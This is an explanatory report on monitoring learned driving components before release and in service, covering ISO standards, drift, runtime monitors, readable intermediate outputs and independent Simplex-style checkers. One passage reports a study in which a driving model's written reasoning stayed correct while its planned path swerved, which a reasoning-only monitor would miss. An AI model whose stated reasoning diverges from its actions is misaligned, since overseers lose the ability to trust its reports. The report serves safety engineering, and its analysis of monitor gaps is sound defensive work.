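# Monitoring Machine-Learning Components in Vehicles Before Release and in Service: Architectures That Make Oversight Possible

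## What is monitored in a learned driving system, before release and on the road

Driver-assistance and automated driving systems use software to work out what surrounds a vehicle and to choose how it should move. Programmers used to write nearly all of that software as explicit rules. In current vehicles, neural networks trained on recorded examples do a growing share of this work. They detect pedestrians and lane markings, estimate where other road users will go and, in some designs, choose the path. A machine-learning component is a part of the software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

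Manufacturers and regulators have to judge such components at two stages. Pre-release monitoring means measuring what a component has learned, during training and testing, before it drives customers. In-service monitoring means watching the component and its results while vehicles are in use, on board or across the fleet. Both depend on the architecture, meaning how engineers divide the driving software into parts, what passes between the parts and what checks them. Engineers disagree about which architecture makes oversight easiest. Some want software that produces readable results at each step. Some rely on a separate checker that can overrule the learned driver. Others would train one network to turn sensor data into a path and judge it by how it drives.

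### From camera frame to brake

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car will cover that distance in a little over two seconds. A camera behind the windscreen records a frame, which is a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel, and the software must turn those numbers into brake pressure.

Perception comes first and turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, 2026) distinguishes a low level, which extracts edges, textures and simple shapes, from a high level, which combines them into recognised objects and an interpreted scene. The boundary is loose in practice, and the paper also assigns the first detection of vehicles and pedestrians to the low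 level. Convolutional neural networks, which pass small learned filters across the image, do much of this processing. For a frame showing a pedestrian, they might output a box around the person, a label, a distance, a speed and a confidence score.

Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. A simple version extends the current motion in a straight line, while a learned version is trained on many recorded crossings. Planning then chooses a path and speed for the car, in this case a hard stop in lane. A planner can consist of written rules, a numerical search over candidate paths or a trained network. Control converts the chosen path into brake pressure and steering angle many times a second, usually with conventional equations. An emergency braking system may reduce prediction and planning to little more than an estimate of the time to collision.

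An error early in the chain can make the car act wrongly even when every later function works as designed. If perception misses a pedestrian, prediction doesn't estimate that person's motion, the planner treats the lane as free and the controller holds the car's speed. Perception also supplies the evidence on whether the car is inside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its developers designed the system. In an example from Abbaspour and colleagues, if perception wrongly indicates that lane markings and road layout meet the conditions for a hands-off highway feature, the feature can switch on and prompt drivers to let go of the wheel where they still need to steer.

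The four functions need not be separate programs. Developers can train an end-to-end model as a whole, from sensor data to a path or control command, with no fixed point where perception stops and planning begins. Some end-to-end models also produce intermediate results that people can read, such as objects, lanes and predicted paths, while others produce only the path.

### Why no complete specification exists

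Engineers can specify what the software in a conventional component must do and trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. A brake controller, for example, might have to reach a given pressure within a set number of milliseconds of a command. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the equivalent would be for recognising a pedestrian. People form such categories partly from examples, and rules capture them only in part. Any definition must cover someone crouching, someone pushing a bicycle and someone half hidden behind a mattress they are carrying.

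The training set cannot replace the missing specification. A specification covers every possible input, possibly infinitely many, whereas a training set is finite, may not represent road conditions well, and tends to contain few dangerous cases because they are rare. Reading the code does not help much either, because a neural network performs the same multiplications and additions whether it is a good detector or a bad one. The difference lies in millions of numerical weights that no reviewer can interpret one by one.

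Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the 83 software methods in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, and calculated what share of the checking methods engineers could still apply, counting highly recommended methods double. If a component has no specification but people can interpret its implementation, 50% of the verification methods (such as inspection and walkthroughs) and 52% of the testing methods still apply. If it has a specification but people cannot interpret its implementation, 26% of the verification methods and 97% of the testing methods apply. A pedestrian-detecting network usually lacks both a specification and an interpretable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that case, but the shares can be no higher than the lower figure for each type of method, about a quarter for verification and half for testing. The scores weight methods by how strongly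 the standard recommends them, not by how many defects each would catch, so they are better evidence of how well the standard fits the software than of how safe the software is.

Developers therefore rely on statistics. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) lists measures that suit learned components. Developers can compute precision (the share of reported pedestrians who are real) and recall (the share of real pedestrians that the network reports), each with a confidence interval. They can also add noise to the input and measure how far performance falls, have experts design difficult cases, and analyse the model itself to find inputs likely to make it fail. All of these measures give evidence about the inputs that developers tried or sampled.

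### Faults, mistakes and unfamiliar inputs

A car can miss the pedestrian for different reasons, one of which is a hardware or software fault. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of ISO 26262, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause an element to fail. Radiation may flip a bit in the memory that holds the network's weights, or a programmer may have swapped two colour channels in the code that prepares the image. In both cases the network may be well trained, but the onboard computer is not running it, or feeding it images, as the developers intended.

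A network can also be wrong about a familiar input when both the network and its hardware are sound. For example, it may miss a pedestrian in an ordinary coat in daylight, even though the training set contains thousands of similar images. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, call this a generalisation error or in-distribution error. They attribute it to networks too small for the task, overfitting (learning accidental details of the training data) and training data with too little variety.

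An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which the developers trained the component, such as a new class of object, an odd pose or viewpoint, or an unusual image texture. A person in an inflatable costume might be one example. Schotschneider and colleagues note that networks tend to extend learned patterns to such inputs and attach high confidence to wrong answers. A confidence score therefore gives the least warning when it is most needed. The line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not sharp. When a gap in the training data causes an error, the input can count as either, depending on how broadly one describes the data. Deliberate attacks, such as a printed patch that disrupts a sign detector, are a further problem that belongs partly to cybersecurity.

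These causes require different monitors. Running a calculation twice on separate hardware may catch the flipped bit, but both copies will make the same mistake about the pedestrian in the coat. A detector of unfamiliar images may flag the costume but would not be expected to flag the coat, which is a familiar sight.

### Drift

All of this concerns single frames. Drift concerns the whole stream of situations that vehicles meet, and how it changes over time. Write x for an input, such as a camera frame, and y for the correct output, such as the right label. The probability of meeting a given pair splits into two factors:

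P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) defines drift as any difference between the joint distribution P(x, y) at one time and at the next. This distribution combines P(x), which describes how often each kind of input occurs, with P(y|x), which describes which output is correct for a given input. A test score obtained before release is an average over the distribution at the time of the test. If the distribution later changes, the network's true score can change even if the network stays the same.

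When a new type of scooter comes on the market, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes. Cameras begin to record a shape that was rare or absent in the training data, but the correct answer for each image does not change, because a person on a scooter is still a road user to avoid. Researchers call this data drift, covariate drift or virtual concept drift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) proposes the narrower name "pure covariate drift" for cases in which P(y|x), the distribution of answers for a given input, stays constant. The first scooter is an out-of-distribution input, while the drift is the growing share of scooters among road users. This drift does harm only if the network handles scooters worse than it handled earlier inputs.

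P(y) changes when more cyclists ride in summer. Each cyclist looks as cyclists always did, but the mix of correct labels is different. The literature has the names label drift and prior probability shift for this. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) adds that such a shift can alter P(y|x) too, which is less obvious. Take invented figures for a junction where everyone is either a pedestrian or a cyclist. Suppose that 40% of cyclists and 4% of pedestrians appear at a distance as the same blurred silhouette. In winter 5% of the people there are cyclists, and Bayes' rule makes the chance that a silhouette is a cyclist

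(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.04) ≈ 0.34

In summer, with 20% cyclists, the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.71 that the image shows a cyclist. The most likely label for an identical image switches from pedestrian to cyclist, so a network that learned the winter proportions will misclassify images more often.

P(y|x) changes when a sign takes on a new meaning. Suppose a country keeps its town-entry sign but lowers the speed limit it implies from 50 to 30 km/h. The images stay the same, but the correct output changes. If P(x) has not changed, comparing images alone cannot reveal the change, and someone has to supply the new correct outputs. The usual names for such a change are concept shift and real concept drift. *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for drift detection, reserves "concept drift" for a change in P(y|x), whereas *Learning under Concept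 Drift* applies it to any change in the joint distribution. Two engineers who both report "no concept drift" may therefore have checked different things.

A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, and one that was present from the start but went unnoticed is easy to confuse with drift. Suppose a car fails to recognise wheelchair users from behind at dusk, and meets this situation once per million kilometres on average. A test programme of 500,000 kilometres has about a 61% chance (e^−0.5) of never meeting it. After release, 10,000 cars each driving 40 kilometres a day cover 400,000 kilometres daily and will meet it about every two and a half days. Reports would start to arrive soon after launch and might look like a decline in performance, although neither the road nor the network had changed. A drift test comparing this month's data with last month's would correctly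 find no change. The remedy for an old failure mode is more examples of the missing case, while with drift, engineers also need to ask which earlier test results still hold.

### Where a monitor can look

A runtime monitor is onboard software that continuously checks whether a component's output can be trusted. Schotschneider and colleagues describe the monitored network as two stages. The first turns an input x into internal activations z, the numbers that pass between the network's layers, and the second turns z into an output y. A monitor can read any of x, z and y.

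An input monitor can detect a blinded camera or a frame unlike the training images before the network produces any output. Schotschneider and colleagues judge that input monitors are effective for obvious anomalies but have difficulty with subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions. Monitoring activations gives more information about why an error arises, for instance through an unusual pattern in a hidden layer, but it often takes a lot of computing power. Outputs are the simplest to monitor because the monitor needs no access to the network's interior. It can check the confidence score, or check that a pedestrian present in one frame has not vanished in the next. However, a wrong output may have as high a confidence score as a right one, as already described for unfamiliar inputs.

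The architecture determines which of these points engineers can access. With a separate perception network, y is a list of objects, which a monitor can compare with radar or with earlier frames. With an end-to-end model that outputs only a path, y is the path. A path straight ahead looks the same whether the network correctly found the road empty or overlooked a pedestrian, so an output monitor needs another source of information about the pedestrian. If the model also outputs readable intermediate results, a monitor can check those too. Access also depends on what the supplier provides. A carmaker that buys a camera unit delivering only an object list may have neither the raw image nor the activations. A monitor that uses activations depends on a particular set of weights, so engineers may have to rebuild it each time they retrain the network.

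A checker is a separate on-board function that tests a proposed path or command and can reject or replace it, regardless of the state of the network that proposed it. The vehicle then needs a fallback, such as slowing, stopping or handing over to a driver.

The word "online" is ambiguous in this literature. In research on driving models, it often refers to a closed-loop test, in which the system's output affects what happens next. These tests are usually run in a simulator before release. Skoglund and colleagues use "online monitoring" to mean detecting deviations during normal operation, and ISO 26262 likewise uses "online" for diagnostic tests that run inside the vehicle. A good online result may therefore mean that a model drove well in simulation or that a monitor worked in a customer's car. The terms "closed-loop test" and "in-service monitoring" avoid this ambiguity.

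### What the ISO standards ask for

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divides the safety of these systems among several documents, largely by the cause of the hazard.

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) deals with faults. Developers rate each hazardous event by the severity of the harm, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event could occur, and how well the people involved could control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, or the label QM (quality management) where the standard sets no special safety requirements. Higher levels require more rigorous development. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises the software-level requirements as specified safety requirements, verification of each unit, integration checks and tests of the embedded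 software. The requirements are based on the assumption that the intended function is itself safe. The standard defines a failure as the result of a fault, so a fault-free network that does not detect a pedestrian has not failed in the standard's sense.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), numbered ISO 21448 and known as SOTIF, covers hazards that arise without a fault, because the system's specification or performance is insufficient. Its introduction mentions machine learning. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and evaluate both known hazardous scenarios and the risk from unknown ones. Clause 13, new in the 2022 edition, extends this work to the period after customers start using the function. The hands-off feature described by Abbaspour and colleagues shows why SOTIF matters.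 Under ISO 26262 they rated its unintended activation QM, because the driver remains responsible, but their SOTIF analysis found that it could cause severe injury. They assumed for the sake of the example that the remaining risk was too high, so the case shows a gap in classification but does not measure the danger.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both documents to AI in production vehicles. It covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. It focuses on how developers should build an assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that no unreasonable risk remains. It does not set detailed requirements for every system, because applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. It also covers AI used as a safety mechanism, so it applies to a learned runtime monitor with its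 own safety requirements as well as to the network being monitored. Skoglund and colleagues explain that conventional software inside the same AI system, such as a hand-written step that prepares the sensor data, stays under ISO 26262.

Two clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 deal directly with architecture and monitoring. Clause 10 covers the selection of AI technologies and of architectural and development measures. Annex G gives non-binding examples, and ISO's August 2024 draft of the annex had headings on architectural redundancy, out-of-distribution data, distributional shift and monitoring of a changing environment. Clause 14 covers measures during operation: periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, technical safety measures, field data collection, evaluation of risks found in the field, and retraining followed by renewed validation, approval and deployment.

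Both clauses depend on an earlier step that ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover. It leaves hazard analysis to the other standards, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already derived error rates for the AI component from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. According to the paper, no such derivation is available for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask a person to take over. A developer could therefore have a sound method for showing that a detector misses fewer than a given share of pedestrians, but no agreed way to set that share.

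As of early December 2026, the published editions remain in force, and all three are being revised. The comment period on a working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* closed on 3 March 2026. A second edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage on 3 July, according to the project record for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. ISO/PAS 8800 is to be expanded into a series of full International Standards. On 7 October the responsible committee registered the first two projects, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements and the safety lifecycle. Later parts are to give more detailed requirements for specific methods such as machine learning. The German standards body DIN also lists a project on *Methods and metrics for evaluating road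 vehicle AI safety*, which began in June.

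## The case for visible intermediate results

When a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, the error may lie in perception, prediction or planning. If the software exposes objects, lanes and predicted paths, engineers can tell from a log which function went wrong. They can also test each function before release and compare its output with other evidence while the car drives.

This reasoning was long an argument for modules, separate programs that exchange messages in a fixed format. Three engineers at the software supplier Elektrobit wrote in *Chances and challenges for machine learning in highly automated driving, part 3* (Embedded Computing Design, 2018) that end-to-end learning without such a division was less suitable for verification and validation. Modular software is still the predominant design, according to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026).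 Fixed interfaces let developers assure one module by itself and later update it without assuring the whole system again, provided the module meets its specification. A monitor can also connect at these interfaces. In open-source systems such as Apollo and Autoware, as *REDriver* (2024) explains, it can read or alter the messages between two modules without changing the modules.

### Waymo's and GM's designs

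In December 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo published a design that combines joint training with readable outputs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three main parts:

- A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs objects, their attributes and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that carry learned information but that people cannot read directly.
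- A vision-language model, trained on both images and text, interprets rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane may be physically clear, but this model can output a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route.
- A world decoder uses the results of both to predict what other road users will do, produce a detailed map, generate paths for the car and supply signals for checking those paths.

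Training adjusts every part of the model based on errors in the final output, so the embeddings adapt to the driving task. The model also produces compact representations of objects and road elements. Waymo uses these to check correctness and safety in the car, to run large simulations efficiently, and to score driving during evaluation and training. The network in the car is a smaller copy with the same structure, and a separate validation layer checks its paths. Waymo claims significant benefits over both modular and purely end-to-end designs, but gives no test results for the same model without its structured outputs. The post is therefore good evidence of what Waymo builds, but weaker evidence of how much the readable outputs contribute to safety.

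General Motors published a broader comparison in March 2026. Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, assesses four designs as the company's director of onboard autonomy:

| Design | Advantages according to GM | Disadvantages according to GM |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | Needs little data; engineers can inspect and test each part | Adapts poorly to new areas and rare situations |
| End-to-end | Improves with large amounts of unlabelled driving data | Needs much data; hard to inspect, validate and assure |
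| End-to-end with guardrails | Safer, because physics and road rules constrain the path | Still needs much data; still hard to inspect and validate |
| Compound | Learns end to end but keeps readable tracks and maps | None given |

This assessment is GM's own and contains no measurements. It lists a disadvantage for every design except the one GM favours. In that design, perception decoders turn shared embeddings into tracks (objects followed over time) and maps. The path generator uses the tracks and maps as well as the embeddings, and guardrails check its path against physics, drivable space and safety margins.

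### A requirement derived from braking distance

Readable outputs let engineers set a requirement for one component and test it against labelled data. Hawkins (2025) shows how to do this for a stop-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for the British standards body BSI. Hawkins starts with the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and divides it by the number of signs a car is likely to meet over that distance, which gives a tolerable chance of missing any one sign. The car records many frames of each sign, so the designer also decides how many of those frames must contain a detection. The car's top speed and worst-case braking determine how far away detection has to begin. In the example, the detector must find stop signs on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres, and place them within 1.2 metres of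 their true position.

The same method works for the pedestrian who steps off the kerb. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay t before full braking and a deceleration a, stops in a distance of

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) on a wet road that allows a deceleration of 5 m/s² might start braking after a delay of 0.5 seconds, with 0.3 seconds to collect frames and 0.2 to build up brake pressure. It would then need 6.9 + 19.3 ≈ 26 metres to stop. With a small margin, the requirement could be to detect, in 95% of frames, pedestrians within 30 metres who are on or entering the car's path.

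Whether 95% is enough depends on how the misses cluster. Consecutive frames look alike, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat in one frame will probably miss them in the next. At 20 frames per second, 0.3 seconds gives six frames. Suppose the car brakes if the detector finds the pedestrian in at least four. If misses were independent, a 5% miss rate would delay braking for about one pedestrian in 450. In the extreme case, where the detector finds a person in all six frames or none, it would miss one in 20. Testers therefore need to count missed pedestrians as well as missed frames.

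They also need to break the results down by condition. The table below uses invented figures for the share of frames in which a detector misses a pedestrian.

| Lighting | 0–15 m | 15–30 m |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.5% | 2% |
| Dusk | 1% | 4% |
| Night | 2% | 11% |

If 80% of the test frames come from daylight, 10% from dusk and 10% from night, spread evenly over the two distances, the average miss rate is 1.9%. This average is within the limit, but the miss rate at night beyond 15 metres is more than twice the limit. Engineers can retrain the detector with more night images or restrict the car's speed. By the braking formula, a car that must stop within 15 metres can travel at no more than 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. Testers would have to stage whole encounters at each distance and light level to find the same weakness in a model that outputs only a path.

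Hawkins similarly divides the sign detector's conditions into rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across all of them. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed objects, false detections and the accuracy of the bounding boxes. The selected network stays above 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale.

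The guide also shows that such a figure relies on many assumptions. Mean average precision measures how well boxes overlap in an image, not distance in metres, so developers must still show that 0.90 satisfies the original requirements. The data had too few images of heavy rain, and the example adds synthetic ones, so the result depends on how realistic they are. Hawkins also assumes that a vehicle-level analysis supplies the acceptable number of misses, but, as noted earlier, Level 3 systems have no agreed method for this.

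### The matching check in the car

An on-board check can use the same quantities. At 50 km/h the car moves about 0.7 metres between frames, and a pedestrian walking at up to 2 m/s moves at most 0.1 metres, so the distance to a pedestrian ahead should shrink by 0.6 to 0.8 metres per frame. If a tracked pedestrian vanishes at 20 metres or jumps five metres sideways, the check can detect the error from physics alone.

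Comparing the camera's output with another sensor's can reveal a pedestrian the camera never detected. If lidar measures a person-sized object in the lane within the 26-metre stopping distance, and the camera's object list has nothing there for three frames in a row, the car can slow down. Engineers can use the pre-release table to tune this rule. At night, when the camera misses more people, the car might react after two frames instead of three, though it would also brake unnecessarily more often.

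The manufacturer can count these disagreements across a fleet, group them by distance and lighting, and compare them with the results from before release. If the camera's apparent miss rate at dusk doubles, engineers know which component and which condition to investigate. The count is a lower bound because it leaves out pedestrians whom both sensors missed.

### Finding which part failed

Driving scores can show that a model is unsafe without showing why. *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) added pedestrians moving hazardously to reconstructed scenes and tested seven end-to-end models. The average driving score fell from 88.8 to 47.4, but the part of the score for staying on drivable ground fell by only 0.2 points. These scores do not show whether a model overlooked a pedestrian or detected one and failed to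 respond.

Readable intermediate outputs can help show whether a failure came from perception or planning. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, tested two end-to-end models, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, in a simulator that stages encounters with stationary, oncoming and crossing vehicles. The model's own detections included the other vehicle in 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions and 95.8% of SparseDrive's. The researchers therefore retrained only the planning part, using 50 generated scenes for each model. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 37.5% to 19.2%, and SparseDrive's from 28.0% to 12.2%. The improvement supports the diagnosis that planning was at fault, though retraining a planner could also teach it to compensate for poor perception.

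Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, set a stricter test by replacing the planner. UniAD, an end-to-end model from 2023, produces tracked objects, forecasts of their movement, occupied areas and a map of drivable ground. Look passed these outputs unchanged to sixteen conventional, rule-based planners. In HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from recorded drives, UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of those runs, the best conventional planner completed the route using UniAD's outputs, so Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the cause remains unknown. Look did not run the planners on the simulator's true object positions, which would have helped settle these cases.

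Look could thus attribute 17% of crashes to the planner, while Seyam and colleagues attributed about 96% to planning. The two studies used different models, simulators and criteria. Seyam and colleagues counted a vehicle as detected if the model found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres, regardless of how well the model forecast its motion. Look's conventional planners needed forecasts good enough to drive by. UniAD did not forecast that other cars would steer towards the vehicle, and in those scenarios the best conventional planner did no better than UniAD's own. An object list can therefore show that a detector missed something, but a correct entry in the list does not rule out a bad forecast.

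### Prototypes and auxiliary heads

Developers can also make the inside of a single network easier to read. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an early approach, in which a classifier compares each image with stored examples. An encoder compresses the image into a short vector z, and the network calculates the squared distance ‖z − pⱼ‖² from z to each of a set of learned vectors pⱼ, called prototypes. Weighted sums of these distances determine the probability of each class. A decoder turns each prototype into a picture, so a person can see which examples the image most resembled. Because the distances produce the answer, they are a more faithful explanation than one generated afterwards by a separate method.

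Training minimises a sum of four terms:

L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

E penalises wrong classifications, and R penalises poor reconstruction of the images. R₁ pulls each prototype towards at least one training image, while R₂ pulls each training image towards at least one prototype. The weights λ, λ₁ and λ₂ balance these four terms. When Li and colleagues left out R₁, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images.

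The loss in accuracy was small. On handwritten digits the network scored 99.22%, against 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network. It recognised the viewing angle of rendered cars 93.5% of the time, against 94.2% without the interpretable parts, but that test had only 154 images, so the difference is a single image. On small pictures of clothing it scored 89.95%, within the 87.6–92.5% range of ordinary networks of similar complexity. All of these images show one isolated object, so they are not evidence of how much prototypes would reduce accuracy in a street scene with many partly hidden people. Waymo's and GM's published designs expose objects and maps and include no mention of prototypes.

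Current driving models more often use auxiliary heads, which are extra output branches that share the network's internal features and learn tasks such as detection or mapping. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) measured how these heads affect planning by removing them during training. Without the head that predicts which areas will be occupied, the average error of the planned path rose from 0.57 to 0.82 metres and the collision rate from 0.20% to 0.64%. Removing the mapping head did not worsen either figure, but it raised the share of paths that left the road from 0.32% to 0.71%. Learning to produce readable outputs therefore improved the planned path, at least in these open-loop tests.

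Developers can keep that benefit without running the heads in the car. The planner in PARA-Drive does not read them, so developers can switch them off after training, and the model then runs 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. In *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026) use perception modules only as teachers and discard them after training. Guidance from labelled image regions raised the driving scores of six models by 0.31 to 1.01 points on a demanding benchmark. Guidance from detected objects raised the score of one of them, DrivoR, from 46.3 to 47.7. Better driving gives developers a reason to train with perception labels, but little reason to keep readable outputs in the finished product. Regulators or safety engineers who want those outputs in service may have to ask for them.

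Training a head for path planning can also change what it does well. In *DriveMamba* (2026), enlarging the model's decoder improved planning but slightly lowered its general perception scores, perhaps because the model learned to perceive what mattered for its route. The paper therefore also scores perception on objects and lanes within five metres of the path driven. This measure is closer to what safety requires than an average over the whole scene, but it can leave out a child running towards the road from further away.

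### When the planner uses something else

Waymo's and GM's designs pass embeddings alongside the readable outputs. The planned path may depend mostly on the embeddings, in which case the object list does not explain the path, even if the list correctly includes a pedestrian.

Engineers can test whether a planner uses intermediate outputs by masking them. Yin, Kan and Watzenig (2025), in *MAP*, did this with UniV2X, a model that combines data from vehicles and roadside sensors. Without the tracking outputs, the average path error barely changed, from 3.46 to 3.43 metres, but the collision rate rose from 0.34% to 0.74%. The planner apparently used the tracks to avoid other vehicles, which would not have been visible from the path error alone. But the rates move in steps of about 0.15 percentage points, so the rise reflects only a handful of cases. Yin and colleagues also note that developers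 rarely check whether such outputs are correct.

A driving model's written explanation can fail to match the path it plans. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) slightly altered the input text describing the car's recent movement. The planned path swerved left or right while the model's written reasoning remained correct, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the swerve.

*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) explains in causal terms how a planner can come to rely on the wrong information. Let S be what the model perceives, Y its planned path and C the context, such as weather, traffic density or biases in how the data were collected. Because C influences both S and Y, a planner trained to imitate people learns P(Y|S), which mixes the effect of the perceived objects with that of the context. The relevant quantity for oversight is P(Y|do(S)),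 the distribution of paths when engineers change the perceived objects but not the context. If they delete the pedestrian from S and the car still brakes, something else in the scene caused the braking.

Developers could close the gap by giving the planner only the visible outputs, but this can discard information. A box gives a pedestrian's position and size, but doesn't show that the person is looking at a phone. When Weng and colleagues gave their planner only decoded boxes, its average path error was 1.10 metres and its collision rate was 0.97%. With embeddings from the same part of the network, these fell to 0.54 metres and 0.14%. The comparison probably overstates the loss, because the boxes came without a map, while the embeddings may have carried some information about the road.

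*Look* found a better result for visible outputs when they included forecasts and drivable areas. In closed-loop tests, nine of the sixteen conventional planners scored higher than UniAD's learned planner and seven scored lower. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100, though a newer learned model reached 44.9 on the same scenarios. The simulator added only cars and did not penalise driving in the oncoming lane, so the result may not hold on a street full of pedestrians. Still, it shows that a car whose planner uses a readable interface need not drive worse than one whose learned planner has access to everything.

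Another difficulty arises when modules depend on each other. Whether a pedestrian crosses depends partly on whether the car slows down, so newer designs let prediction and planning influence each other. Ullrich and colleagues argue that assuring each module separately is then not enough, because every message between modules may be permissible while the loop as a whole produces unwanted behaviour.

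Defenders of visible results can reply that an output can help check a path without explaining it. In the design that Agarwal describes, guardrails can compare the path with the tracks and the drivable area. A path that runs through a tracked pedestrian fails this check, however the planner produced it. GM also uses perception outputs in training to penalise collisions and boundary violations, which pushes the planner to account for the objects on the list. The collisions that Seyam and colleagues analysed support this reply. In about 96% of them, the model had detected the other vehicle, so a check would have had an object to compare the path with.

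The reply is weaker when the shared encoder misses the pedestrian. The object list and the embeddings then both lack the person, so the path agrees with the list even though both are wrong. Such misses accounted for only about 4% of DiffusionDrive's collisions, but those encounters involved vehicles, which are larger and easier to detect than a person in dark clothes at night.

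## The case for an independent checker that can overrule the learned driver

A separate function with its own sensors and software might detect a pedestrian that the driving network's shared encoder missed. Some engineers base their safety argument on such a function. They argue that nobody has to understand how the learned driver produces a path, as long as an independent checker tests each path before the car follows it and can replace one that fails.

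An independent checker is attractive partly because good driving is easier to specify than recognition. Monitors for camera perception have to look for indirect signs of error, as Cheng, Gulati and Yan explain in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019), but anyone can state that a path must not cross a space where someone is standing.

Evidence about a checker also stays valid longer than evidence about the driver. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the rate for human drivers at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this through test driving alone would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting the test again. A proof about a checker holds after developers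 retrain the driver, because it does not depend on how the driver works.

### Simplex

Lui Sha set out the idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes its Simplex architecture as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting task. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They let the fast program reorder the list but not add, delete or change items, and they set a timer. If the fast program finishes in time and a quick pass through the list confirms the order, the system uses its result. Otherwise the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever is wrong with the fast program.

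Control systems rarely allow such a complete test, because nobody can tell immediately whether a steering command is the right one. Sha instead proposes checking whether the simple controller could still recover from the state that the command would produce. The system rejects any command that might fail this check and accepts the others without proof that they are correct. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years, and the complex normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise.

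Engineers then have to verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time and that it works correctly despite those faults. They can do this without looking inside the complex part, so the pattern also suits neural networks. But unlike the sorting check, which is given the complete list, a checker in a car must first detect what is on the road.

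### From proposal to fallback and back

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the checker as a filter between the main controller and the machine it controls. In a car, the cycle repeats many times a second:

1. The learned driver proposes a path for the next few seconds.
2. The checker compares the path with its own estimate of where other road users are and where they could move.
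3. If the path passes, the car follows it.
4. If the path fails, the car follows a fallback, such as braking in its lane.
5. When the learned driver's proposals pass again, the car returns to them.

The checker needs its own view of the road, so that it does not miss something just because the learned driver missed it. It also needs a rule that it can evaluate within each cycle. Some monitors compare the car's state with a safe region that engineers calculated in advance. Others calculate on board where the backup controller would take the car from its present state.

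The fallback must be safe from the state the car will be in when the fallback starts. The car in the earlier example needs about 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h on a wet road. If the checker runs every 0.1 seconds, the car moves 1.4 metres between checks, so the checker must reject a path towards a pedestrian while at least 27.4 metres remain. A rejection at 20 metres would be correct but too late to prevent a collision.

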